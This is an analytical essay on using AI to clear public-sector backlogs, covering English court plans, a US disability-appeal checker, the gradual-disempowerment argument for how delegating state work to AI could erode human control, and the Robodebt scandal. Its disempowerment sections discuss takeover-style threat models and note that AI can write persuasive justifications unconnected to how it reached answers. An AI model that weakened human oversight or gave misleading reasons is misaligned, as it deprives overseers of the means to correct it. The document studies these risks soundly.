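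Few people who hold this view defend untested tools outright. In May 2026 the then Master of the Rolls, who headed civil justice in England and Wales, predicted that AI would deliver justice faster and at a more proportionate cost (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026). Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told commercial lawyers in September that "we have no choice but to embrace" the opportunities of AI (Rose, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, 2026). She didn't want lawyers from top firms to use the latest AI and then find a court "stuck in the analogue age". The reasons she gave that day had little to do with the backlog. Ministers who can point to a backlog may also have other motives for adopting AI, as people who blame backlogs on political choices would expect.

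### What waiting does to people

At the end of 2025 the Crown Court had 80,203 open cases, and their median age had risen by 14% in a year, according to *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). The Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026) reports that 21,002 of them, about 26%, had been open for a year or more. By October 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) put that share at almost a third, so long waits had become more common even though the total had grown by less than 1%.

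During a long wait, witnesses forget details and some victims give up on the prosecution. Some defendants spend the time in prison before a jury acquits them.

People who claim US disability benefits have to show that they can't do substantial work, so taking a job while they wait could lead to a denial. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal, about 1.2% of those who appealed. Many were already seriously ill, so the delay didn't necessarily cause their deaths, but any decision came too late to help them. In the UK, asylum seekers generally can't work while they wait, and they don't know whether they will be allowed to stay.

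Delay doesn't hurt everyone. A guilty defendant on bail or someone with a weak asylum claim may welcome it. The average harm from waiting is therefore smaller than the worst cases suggest, though probably still large.

### Comparing a tool with the existing process

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that human decision-making is also opaque and prone to bias, so a government should ask whether a tool would do better than its present staff and procedures, not whether the tool is perfect.

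The present process can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined about 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 US immigration judges over four and a half years. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Clerks generally assigned cases at random, so differences between the applicants probably explain little of that gap. Nationwide, female judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%.

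The Miami figures imply a minimum number of mistakes, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. Suppose both judges had decided the same 100 typical cases. One would have granted 5 and the other 88, so they would have disagreed on at least 83. If each case has a right answer, one of them would have been wrong each time they disagreed. They would have made at least 83 mistakes between them, so one of them would have made at least 42.

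The study refutes the assumption that a case is safe because a person decided it. But it doesn't show that software would decide better, since a model fitted to these two judges' past decisions would reproduce their mistakes. The judges were also extreme, and the decisions are now more than twenty years old.

Put as a rule, the argument is that a tool is worth using when

extra error rate × cost per error < cost of the waiting it removes,

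where the extra error rate is the tool's error rate minus the officials' own. In the invented example from the section on workload, waiting cost 130 per case once the claimant's losses were included, and each mistake cost 2,000. The tool would then be worth using if it added fewer than 6.5 mistakes per 100 cases. If officials got 4% of cases wrong, the office could accept a tool that got 10% wrong.

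That is a generous allowance, and it depends heavily on how serious a mistake is assumed to be. If a wrongful refusal sends someone back to a country where they are in danger, 2,000 is far too low. At 50,000 per mistake, the tool could add only about one mistake in every 400 cases. Some people will reject the calculation whatever the figures, because it lets shorter waits for many people outweigh a disaster for one. They think each applicant has a right to a careful decision, and that an office can't set that right aside to shorten other people's waits.

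### What the courts in England and Wales are trying

On 9 June 2026 David Lammy, then justice secretary, announced a plan to use AI in the Crown Court. The government's press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (2026), describes "AI legal assistants" that would help legal professionals with routine casework, including research and case analysis. Developers would first try them in "highly controlled environments", and the government would consider a rollout only after that. The New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) pointed out that the assistants did not yet exist. The chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said the pilot would need thorough evaluation.

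Judges were also planning to use a separate tool for listing, which means deciding which court hears each case and when. It would identify cases ready for trial and group similar hearings. The Ministry of Justice reported that 26% of listed Crown Court trials needed rescheduling in late 2025. Halving that rate would free up to 13 trial slots in every 100.

Of the plans, using AI for listing, the scheduling of trials, probably suits this view best. The ministry already publishes the share of trials that need rescheduling, so everyone could see whether the tool had helped. Someone might lose a trial date because of a mistake, which matters, but the mistake wouldn't lead to a conviction.

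The Lady Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales, has said that AI might in time also predict which cases will "crack", or end without a full trial, as good listing officers already try to do, according to the Law Gazette. She said AI would not do the judging. Predicting what a defendant will do is a different task from checking whether the papers are ready, so a court that used the same tool for both would need to test it again for predictions.

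Legal research is riskier. The Justice Gap's *Justice Secretary announces plans to integrate AI into Crown Courts* (2026) objects that AI tends to invent case citations and quotations. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance for judges accepts AI for summaries and administrative work but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The June plan names research and case analysis as the two tasks for the new assistants. The controlled trials may show that a specially built assistant does both well, but the results would have to justify changing the advice that judges now receive.

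The only saving the government put a number on in June was a forecast for the probation service, which supervises offenders outside prison. Every probation officer in England and Wales now has Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes their conversations with offenders. The government said it "could free up" 18,750 calendar days a year. That is 450,000 hours if a calendar day means 24 hours, or about 141,000 if it means a working day of seven and a half hours. The probation caseload was 258,332 in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Data*, so the tool could save between about half an hour and an hour and three-quarters per offender a year. That would be useful, but probation is a different service from the one with 80,000 open cases.

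Ministers don't claim that AI will clear those cases. Sackman said investment and greater efficiency were starting to stabilise the backlog but could not reverse it without structural reform, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges*. In October the government dropped one of its main structural reforms, a plan for judges to hear more Crown Court trials without a jury.

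### The judges' conditions

On 9 October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It describes the judges' approach as "cautious but positive" and allows AI to support their decisions. Judges may not let AI determine the outcome of a case or displace their own reasoning, assessment of the evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026). They may use only approved tools, and the statement directly addresses function creep by requiring a steering group that Birss chairs to assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

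In pilots, judges have tried AI for transcribing, summarising and redacting documents, and for building chronologies. Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the pilots also tested how reliable the output was and how much checking it needed. Judges must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and they remain fully accountable for it.

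Some people who are wary of AI also support this division of labour. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, thinks AI can help judges manage and summarise large amounts of material but should never take over judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

Summarizing evidence is not entirely separate from assessing it. A summary of 2,000 pages omits most of their content, and deciding what to omit is partly an assessment of the evidence. The judge can guard against this by reading the originals, but then the summary saves little time. If the judge reads only the passages that the summary refers to, the summary saves much more time, but the judge won't notice a relevant document that it left out. The more strictly judges follow the rule on checking, the less AI can reduce the backlog, so the time reviewers actually spend on each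 case matters a great deal.

### A checker for US disability appeals

The US Social Security Administration's Insight tool fits this view better than most. Claimants who lose a hearing can ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision. Insight checks the text of a decision for about 30 kinds of possible flaw, according to Engstrom, Ho and colleagues' *Government by Algorithm* (2020). For instance, it can help staff spot a decision that contradicts itself about what work the claimant can do.

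The agency's inspector general reported in 2019 that Insight had helped appeals staff process cases more efficiently and had improved the quality of their work. This is better evidence than an estimate of days saved, because it covers quality as well as speed. But Insight checks the written decision, which can be consistent and still wrong, for example when a judge disbelieves an honest claimant.

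Insight is also relatively safe because it looks for problems in text that a person has already written. If it misses one, the claimant is usually no worse off, though that would change if staff began to read less carefully when Insight found nothing. Its success is weak evidence for tools that write the first draft, because a mistake in a draft reaches the claimant unless somebody catches it.

### Testing while people wait

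Critics object that governments measure the time a tool saves but often don't measure its mistakes. The June announcement has a figure for days saved in probation but none for errors in the transcripts. This is partly because managers can measure time by comparing hours before and after, but to find mistakes they need experienced staff to recheck cases, and an office with a backlog can least spare those staff. An office can therefore report a real saving without knowing whether its decisions have become worse.

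Supporters of wider use reply that testing takes time and that people suffer while they wait. That's true, but how much wider use this justifies depends on what the office does during testing. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a month and expects to use a tool for five years. The tool prevents 130 units of harm from waiting per case, and each extra mistake does 2,000 units of harm. A good tool adds 2 mistakes per 100 cases, for a net benefit of 90 units per case. A bad one adds 10, for a net harm of 70 units per case. The office thinks there is a 60% chance that the tool is good, and six months of testing would show whether it is.

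| Plan | Expected net benefit over five years |
|---|---|
| Use the tool now and never measure its mistakes | 1.56 million |
| Test for six months, then use it only if it is good | 2.92 million |
| Use it now, measure its mistakes, and stop after six months if it is bad | 3.07 million |

The reply is right that testing first has a drawback. Over those six months, the office gives up an expected benefit of about 156,000, the difference between the last two plans. But never measuring gives up about ten times as much, because a bad tool then stays in use for the full five years. With these figures, never measuring would be better than testing first only if the office were already about 89% sure that the tool was good.

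The harm of delay can justify using a tool before its tests are complete, but it doesn't justify failing to test. The third plan also assumes that the office can stop using the tool. If managers have let staff go in the meantime, as in the invented benefits office, they may find after six months that they can't do the work without it, and the third plan then becomes the first. The people whose cases are processed during those six months also bear the risk without having agreed to it, which is easier to defend for a trial date than for an asylum refusal.

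### Evidence that should make supporters stop

Someone who supports wider use of AI because of delay should give up on a tool that doesn't shorten the wait, even if it saves staff time. If the Crown Court is short of barristers or courtrooms, a judge who finishes the paperwork sooner may still have no trial to hear. Supporters should judge a tool by whether people get their decisions earlier, with no rise in successful appeals or repeat applications.

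Supporters should also stop using the tool if it adds more mistakes than the shorter wait can justify. To check this, an office has to measure its officials' error rate as well as the tool's, ideally by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing either result. It also needs error rates for separate groups, because a tool could do well overall but badly for people who speak a rare language or have an unusual illness. Setting the limit on errors in advance would help, since managers who rely on a tool will be tempted to find its error rate acceptable. The June announcement promises "clear standards for safe and ethical use" but gives no error rate that would end a trial.

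A safer way to shorten waits would be another reason to stop the wider use of AI. Governments have options besides using AI and leaving people to wait, which are the only two that the argument from delay compares. In October 2026 the government announced up to £5 million for case coordinators in every Crown Court, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026). The coordinators find and fix problems in a case before they delay it, which is close to what ministers hope the listing tool will do. If they cut waits as much as an AI assistant would, the harm of delay would no longer be a reason to accept the assistant's extra mistakes.

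## The view that delegation adds up to a loss of human control

The argument from delay assesses one tool in one office. A government could apply it carefully in a thousand offices, approve a tool in each, and never consider the combined effect. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that decisions like these could end with people losing control of the economy, culture and the state, even if nobody planned it and no AI system tried to seize power. In their account, it would be enough for AI to do people's work better or more cheaply than people do.

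### The argument, applied to the state

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and partly because states need them. A state needs staff, who can refuse an order, leak it or apply it gently. It is funded largely by taxes on people's work, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also relies on most people obeying the law voluntarily, since it could never police them all. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get, and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

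AI would weaken that need. If software decides the claims, fewer officials remain who could refuse an order. If most tax comes from companies that run on AI, tax revenue depends less on people's health and schooling. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a bureaucracy keeps working because its officials can interpret instructions from above, and that identical AI systems could replace the variety of moral outlooks among them. Relying on one supplier's system also gives that supplier, or anyone else who can disable the system, a way to blackmail the government.

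None of the replacements has to look like a loss of control. One minister may approve a summarising tool to shorten a queue, and the next may let the tool draft decisions for the same reason. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. An official who signs AI drafts all day already works in such a team. Institutions may prefer these teams if they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well.

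The feedback that corrects institutions then weakens. In the invented sickness benefits office, an official who reads whole files may notice that a new form confuses people with brain injuries and mention it to a manager. A tool that scores the forms won't flag such problems unless somebody thought to set it up to do so. Politicians may also hear less from officials and rely on AI for advice on what the law is and how to change it.

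Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, culture and the state affect one another. People can often use one to correct another, as when voters make a government regulate companies. If people lose influence over all three, they have few ways left to correct any of them. This is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues mean by an "effectively irreversible" loss. People would lack the means to restore human control, even if nobody forbade it.

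*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they will never again have a realistic way to restore it. The second condition is very demanding. An agency that would need five years and a large budget to manage without its software is in trouble but doesn't meet that condition.

### Where a backlog would come in

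Much of the pressure to delegate in this argument comes from competition, because companies and countries that keep slower human workers lose ground to those that don't. Criminal courts don't face this competition, since nobody can take a burglary trial elsewhere when the Crown Court is slow. But a backlog could have a similar effect in public offices, because it gives managers a reason, often a good one, for each step in delegating work to AI.

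If the agency gave up the tool, the queue would return, as in the invented benefits office, and by then the staff may have lost the skills to clear it. *AI Debris* (2026) calls this "capability debris" and argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human judgement it displaced. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers may gradually hand over important tasks and lose their skills through lack of practice, though it presents this as conceivable rather than measured.

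Such skills can take many years to build. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes a researcher asking a California unemployment claims processor why he kept referring questions to senior colleagues. The processor replied, "I've only been here 17 years."

A hypothetical example shows how returning to human decisions can take longer the more years an agency relies on an AI tool. Suppose an agency has 100 officials who can decide a case from scratch. Each year 12% of those who remain leave, and their replacements learn only to check the tool's output. After ten years 28 are left, and after twenty years 8. Suppose the agency then starts training people to decide cases from scratch, each official who can do so (including the newly trained) trains one more every two years, and nobody leaves in the meantime. The agency would have 100 such officials again within four years if it started with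 28, but would need eight years if it started with 8.

In this example, the agency can go back as long as some experienced officials remain, and even after the last one leaves, it could hire from elsewhere. But the longer it waits, the longer going back takes, and cases pile up during the retraining, so a minister facing an election in two years may never choose to start.

### What AI can already do with a case

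Loss of human control is not a remote concern, because AI can already do some of the work of a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly, and its decisions were not affected by sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant but had influenced the judges. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o, so the result probably understates what AI can now do with a legal record.

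Reading large numbers of cases has also become cheap. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used a freely downloadable model, on a single server, to categorise a large set of Canadian court decisions. The researchers first compared its answers on 600 decisions with a benchmark that a larger model helped produce. About 95% of the refugee claims that the small model labelled late were also late in the benchmark. It found 37 of the 46 late claims and marked most of the others as unclear. People also checked a sample of the results, which the researchers consider necessary for relying on them.

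Those were finished judgments, in which a judge had already set out the facts, whereas a raw file may lack a document that the decision depends on. *Learning When Not to Decide* warns that language models write fluent, confident answers whether or not they have enough evidence, while good unemployment officials know when to stop and ask for more evidence. Colorado and New Hampshire have nevertheless begun trying AI assistants for this work. Colorado says its tools should help officials rather than replace their judgement.

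The experiment with GPT-4o will please people worried about delay. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though, competent tools also take over most easily, because nobody can cite bad decisions as a reason to stop using them.

### Rule by algorithm

Well before chatbots, John Danaher asked in *The Threat of Algocracy* whether government by algorithm could be legitimate. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people in the system can do. Such a system may still have many officials. He argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces the scope for both.

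His example is an Amazon warehouse. An algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so books may sit next to kettles. The workers know that the purpose is to save space and time, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm directs them. A court would be in a similar position if its judges could find their way around a 10,000-page file only by asking an AI tool.

Danaher notes that tax authorities are often short of staff and that algorithms can search financial records tirelessly for signs of evasion. Because of such benefits, he doesn't think people should simply resist the use of algorithms. He also doubts that human review solves the problem. A reviewer may be unable to follow how the system reached its answer, and if only experts can follow it, everyone else has to trust the experts.

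Volkov (2025) replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that secretive government is illegitimate because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, not because opacity is wrong in itself. Volkov doubts that these standards apply as strongly to algorithms. If Volkov is right, Danaher needs another reason to call algocracy illegitimate. The reply is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because even a system that everyone understood could still reduce the state's need for people.

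### Visible crises and invisible skills

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, tries to explain why institutions would let this happen by pointing to policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting dangers that are harder to see. Sahoo argues that an institution under pressure to respond quickly comes to treat human deliberation as a burden and delegates more to AI. People then get less practice and become worse at deciding, which makes further delegation look sensible. Eventually they can no longer challenge what the AI recommends. Sahoo has very advanced future AI in mind, but the description also fits a backlog well, because ministers have to answer for the queue every quarter, while almost nobody publishes figures on whether officials can still decide a case without AI.

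Sahoo also puts this into an equation:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if people's skills go unused).

If an institution delegates everything and its people stop practising, each year they lose 17% of their remaining ability to challenge and change AI recommendations, and have about 6% left after 15 years. At these rates, Sahoo finds that institutions pass a point of no return in 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years at the slowest rates Sahoo tries and 8 to 12 years at the fastest.

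Sahoo thinks the conclusion is robust because every version ends the same way. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall or stay level, whatever the rates. In the example of the 100 officials, allowing for training was enough to make the loss reversible.

The paper's historical test is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention, in constant dollars, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. At most this suggests that emergencies crowd out long-term work, since AI made few budget decisions in those years. Sahoo also gives the 2007 figure as about 86% of total federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent trillions of dollars that year. The account is useful for describing what might happen, but its dates shouldn't be used for planning.

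### Were institutions ever on the public's side?

Kulveit and colleagues' first premise can be disputed. In the 1930s, American consuls kept Jewish refugees out by insisting on paperwork, which shows that a system can turn cruel without its human officials being replaced. Anyone persuaded by Eubanks will also doubt that welfare offices ever served the poor well.

The paper anticipates this objection. It says that institutions satisfy people's preferences to some degree, not that they are just, and that AI threatens that. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that institutions stay decent because the state needs people. Many governments pay pensions to retired people and disability benefits to people who can't work, although they need neither group's labour. One could answer that these people vote, and that their working relatives would object if the payments stopped. If hardly anyone's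 work were needed, that protection might disappear too. No modern state has been in that position, so there is little evidence either way.

The claim about lost skills doesn't depend on how well an office treated claimants, because the office can become unable to decide cases without its software either way.

### States have delegated before

Legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies with far more expertise. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how American administrative law keeps such agencies under control. Congress must give an agency a principle to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. The agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons, and the public can comment on new rules before they take effect. Judges who can't tell whether a technical decision is right can still check that the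 agency met these requirements.

Overseers can also take power back, even after decades of delegation. From 1984, American courts often deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended this practice because it gave agencies too much autonomy.

But the judges could do that because they could still read a statute without the agency's help. If agencies, courts and legislators all come to rely on similar AI models, they may miss the same mistakes. A language model can also write a convincing justification that had little to do with how it produced its answer, so checking its written reasons may reveal less than checking an honest official's. Caputo hopes that methods for studying a model's internal workings will eventually let overseers learn more about an AI system than they can about a human agency.

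AI might even strengthen oversight. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that overseers often check only whether an agency followed the required steps, because they lack the time and expertise to judge the result. AI could help them judge it, and could make it easier for people to have decisions against them reviewed. Sahoo, however, fears that a formal appeals system in which almost nobody wins would make delegation look legitimate and so encourage more of it. How often appeals succeed, and whether agencies change anything afterwards, should show which of these happens.

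### People chose the policy

In the scandals that critics cite most often, including Robodebt, ministers and officials set the aims, and the software carried them out. One could conclude that the danger is powerful people using AI against others, and that talk of humanity losing control hides who is responsible.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a version of this objection about the future. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence when states no longer need their work. But he sees no reason why the people who run governments and AI companies would lose theirs, as long as AI does what they want and tells them the truth. That would be a concentration of power, which he thinks is about ten times more likely than all of humanity losing control of AI that works as intended.

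Duvenaud replies that people at the top can lose their power while keeping their titles. In Wiblin's interview with him, he compares them to kings who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. The comparison is imperfect, because English kings lost much of their power to other people, through a civil war, an execution and a deposition. A closer case might be a minister who remains legally responsible for a benefits system that nobody in the department can run or change without AI.

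Whether control has passed to a small elite or to nobody may make little difference to someone claiming a benefit, but the remedies differ. Voters can remove a minister who misuses a tool, whereas a new minister wouldn't help if the department's staff no longer knew how to work without it. The past scandals are evidence of misuse, but poor evidence that no human was in control.

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad at all, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that shared people's aims might serve them better. He also expects people to notice problems and fix them as they appear, because the process is gradual. This second argument depends on how well institutions notice problems. A slow change gives an office more time to react, but it can also erode the skills the office would need to do so. The disagreement remains very wide, with Duvenaud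 putting the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%.

### Signs to look for

Duvenaud mentions a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much control people are losing. Sahoo suggests measuring, among other things, how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long experts stay in their jobs. The following evidence would be informative in a public office with a backlog.

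| What to check | Supports the view | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| How often officials override the tool | Almost never, and they miss errors planted as a test | Rarely, but they still catch planted errors |
| Whether officials can decide cases unaided | They are slower and make more mistakes than before the tool arrived | They do about as well as before |
| Attempts to withdraw a tool | The office fails, or gives up because nobody can do the work | The office withdraws it and keeps up with its cases |
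| Orders from a court or minister | Officials accept the order but can't change the results | The results change soon afterwards |
| Experienced staff | They leave, and newcomers learn only to check output | The office keeps training people to do the whole job |

Falling overrides are ambiguous by themselves. If officials override only wrong answers, then

override rate = tool's error rate × share of errors officials catch.

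Suppose a tool gets 10% of cases wrong and officials catch half of the errors, so they override it in 5% of cases. A year later, the override rate has fallen to 1%. The tool may have improved until it gets only 2% wrong, with officials still catching half of the errors, or it may be as bad as before, with officials now catching only one error in ten. Managers could find out which by planting known errors and measuring the share that officials catch. They could also test officials' unaided skill by taking the tool away for a random sample of files each year.

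A failed attempt to stop using a tool is the most direct evidence of lost control, because it shows that people wanted to go back and couldn't. Successful withdrawals, such as Indiana's decision to end its contract with IBM, count against the view, but less than they seem to, because the offices that depend most on a tool may never try to give it up. The known attempts therefore probably come from places where leaving was easier.

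Even a clear failure in one office would be much less severe than what Kulveit and colleagues predict. A benefits agency that can't work without its software may still obey a court, and a legislature can still pay for new staff. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis would gain much more support if courts, legislators and voters all saw that something was wrong and tried to change it, but none of them could.

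## What caused Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from tax records, is a good case for testing these views because investigators saw much of its internal paperwork. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission that received more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces her preface and overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a chapter-by-chapter summary. Richard Glenn had investigated the scheme in 2017, while it was still running, as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who handles complaints about government departments, and had reached a much milder conclusion.

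Two departments shared responsibility. Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, while Social Services looked after the policy and the law behind them.

### Twenty thousand checks a year

People on benefits had to declare their earnings every fortnight. From 2004, the Department of Human Services compared these declarations with the yearly earnings that employers reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that this identified roughly 300,000 possible mismatches a year. The department ranked them by risk and investigated the top 20,000 or so. It did not investigate the other 280,000, about 93%, because doing so by hand cost too much.

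A mismatch was only a reason to review the person's file. An official asked the person for payslips and, if those weren't enough, used the department's legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. The official could spread the yearly income figure evenly over the period only after trying every other way to find out what the person had earned.

In 2007–08, about 17% of the mismatches turned out not to be debts once officials had contacted the person, and by 2009–10 the share was about a quarter. The comparison was therefore a fairly good way to choose which files to open, at least among the riskiest ones, but it had not been shown to be reliable as proof that someone owed money.

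### From a reason to look to a bill

The new scheme arrived in stages.

| Period | Mismatches followed up | What happened if the person didn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | About 20,000 a year | An official asked the employer |
| July 2015 to mid-2016 | 100,000 | An official averaged the yearly figure by hand |
| 2016–17 | 783,000 planned | Software averaged the yearly figure |

For 2016–17, the department planned 39 times as many reviews as it used to do in a year. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of mismatches it used to investigate in a year, but it never sustained the pace it had planned. It renamed the programme in early 2017. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, there were 681,292 reviews under the new name, fewer than the department had planned for a single year.

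The letter gave the yearly earnings figure and told the person to confirm it online. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letter so that people would have to respond that way. If the person didn't reply, or confirmed the figure without breaking it down by fortnight, the software divided the yearly figure evenly across the period of employment and calculated a debt. Officials no longer asked employers, so people had to disprove debts going back about five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

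Human Services went beyond the validated use in every way the hypothetical benefits office could. It used the comparison for a new task, proving debts. It also applied the comparison to lower-risk mismatches and to people who had left benefits years before and might have moved house. It dropped the employer check and let the result take effect unless the person objected. Glenn noticed the change in population and warned that the lower-risk mismatches might turn out to be debts less often.

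The department also rushed the launch. According to Holmes, it introduced the full online system without properly evaluating the trial or testing the screens with the people who would use them. The software sometimes counted the same job twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. In this example, which uses invented rates, benefit falls by half of any income above A$300 a fortnight. The person correctly declares no income while on benefit and correctly receives the full amount.

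The employer reports A$13,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment. The software then calculates:

average income = 13,000 ÷ 26 = 500 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = ½ × (500 − 300) = 100 a fortnight

supposed debt = 100 × 13 = 1,300

The person owes nothing but gets a bill for A$1,300. At first the department also automatically added a 10% "recovery fee" if someone didn't respond, which would raise the bill to A$1,430.

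The A$13,000 is correct, and it's all the tax office needs, because income tax depends on the total for the year. But benefit depends on when the money came in. Averaging ignores the timing and assumes the person earned the same amount every fortnight, which is least likely to be true of people who move in and out of work, as many people on benefit do.

Averaging can also understate a real debt. Suppose someone stays on benefit all year, earns A$1,000 in every second fortnight and declares none of it. The true overpayment is half of A$700 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$4,550, as long as the benefit is worth at least A$350 a fortnight. Averaging gives A$100 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$2,600. The method can therefore undercharge people who hid irregular earnings, even though it bills people who honestly claimed only when they were out of work.

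The case of Ms H, one of Glenn's complainants, was similar to the first example. She left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefits. Her employer's return covered the whole year, so the system spread her pay across the year and billed her A$5,874.53. The department told her to get payslips from the business, which had since changed hands several times. Her debt eventually fell to zero.

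Glenn gives figures before and after reassessment for six complainants, including Ms H. The department had billed them a total of A$20,597, but after officials looked at the evidence, the six owed A$1,717, about 8% of the original amount. People are more likely to complain when their bills are badly wrong, so the average bill was probably more accurate than theirs.

### What the department knew before it started

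In 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that officials had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the summary of Holmes's report. The figure doesn't show how big the differences were or whom they favoured. Still, by late January 2017 the department had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system. If the same rate held, about 94,000 of those bills were for the wrong amount.

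The department also ran a trial on 2,600 people. The Royal Commission dates the trial to May and June 2015, after a Cabinet committee had approved the scheme in March, although Glenn wrote that it took place before the government's approval. About 60% of the people didn't respond. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Commission's conclusion that, at full scale, 60% of reviews could therefore be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a briefing on the trial for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. Holmes thought either Campbell had heard the results in person or staff were afraid to give her bad news.

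The trial looked like a financial success. About 70% of reviews produced a debt, and the average debt was A$2,546, or roughly A$1,770 for every review conducted. The budget proposal expected A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each. Claimed debts are not the same as collected money, and Holmes found that the department had overestimated both the number and the size of the debts. Still, a manager who looked only at dollars would have seen little reason to stop, because the department claimed debts from people who did not respond as well as from people proven to owe money.

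### The legal warning

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services warned that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The law required officials to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. In January 2015, another official there advised strongly against the proposal.

In February the two departments' ministers received a paper that said the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed it on 20 February and told the departments to work on that change. By 3 March Human Services had a draft for Cabinet that said no new law was needed. The draft didn't mention averaging, and it claimed that officials would still assess income in the same way.

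Holmes didn't believe anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had really changed in those eleven days, since the number of reviews was the same and the expected savings had barely moved. She also explained that changing the law would have been awkward, because Parliament would have had to alter the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and both Parliament and the public would have objected. She concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Cabinet, and that Morrison had allowed this by not asking why the legal problem had gone away.

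### Complaints, an investigation and tribunal rulings

By Christmas 2016 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debt from a debt collector. Contacts with the Ombudsman about benefits rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 the following January. Colleen Taylor, an official who checked cases, had warned her managers early in 2016 and now wrote to Campbell directly. By July 2017, according to the summary of Holmes's report, the responsible minister knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families thought the scheme had contributed.

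Glenn's investigation could have ended Robodebt. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no statute or case. Officials gave the Ombudsman's office this opinion and withheld the 2014 one. When Glenn's staff pressed them, they handed over the 2014 opinion but said Human Services had since changed the process so that people could correct the figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always allowed corrections.

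In April 2017 Glenn reported that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made its decision. He was right in the narrow sense that the software calculated correctly from that information. In the invented example, that calculation turns an average of A$500 into a debt of A$1,300, but the person owes nothing.

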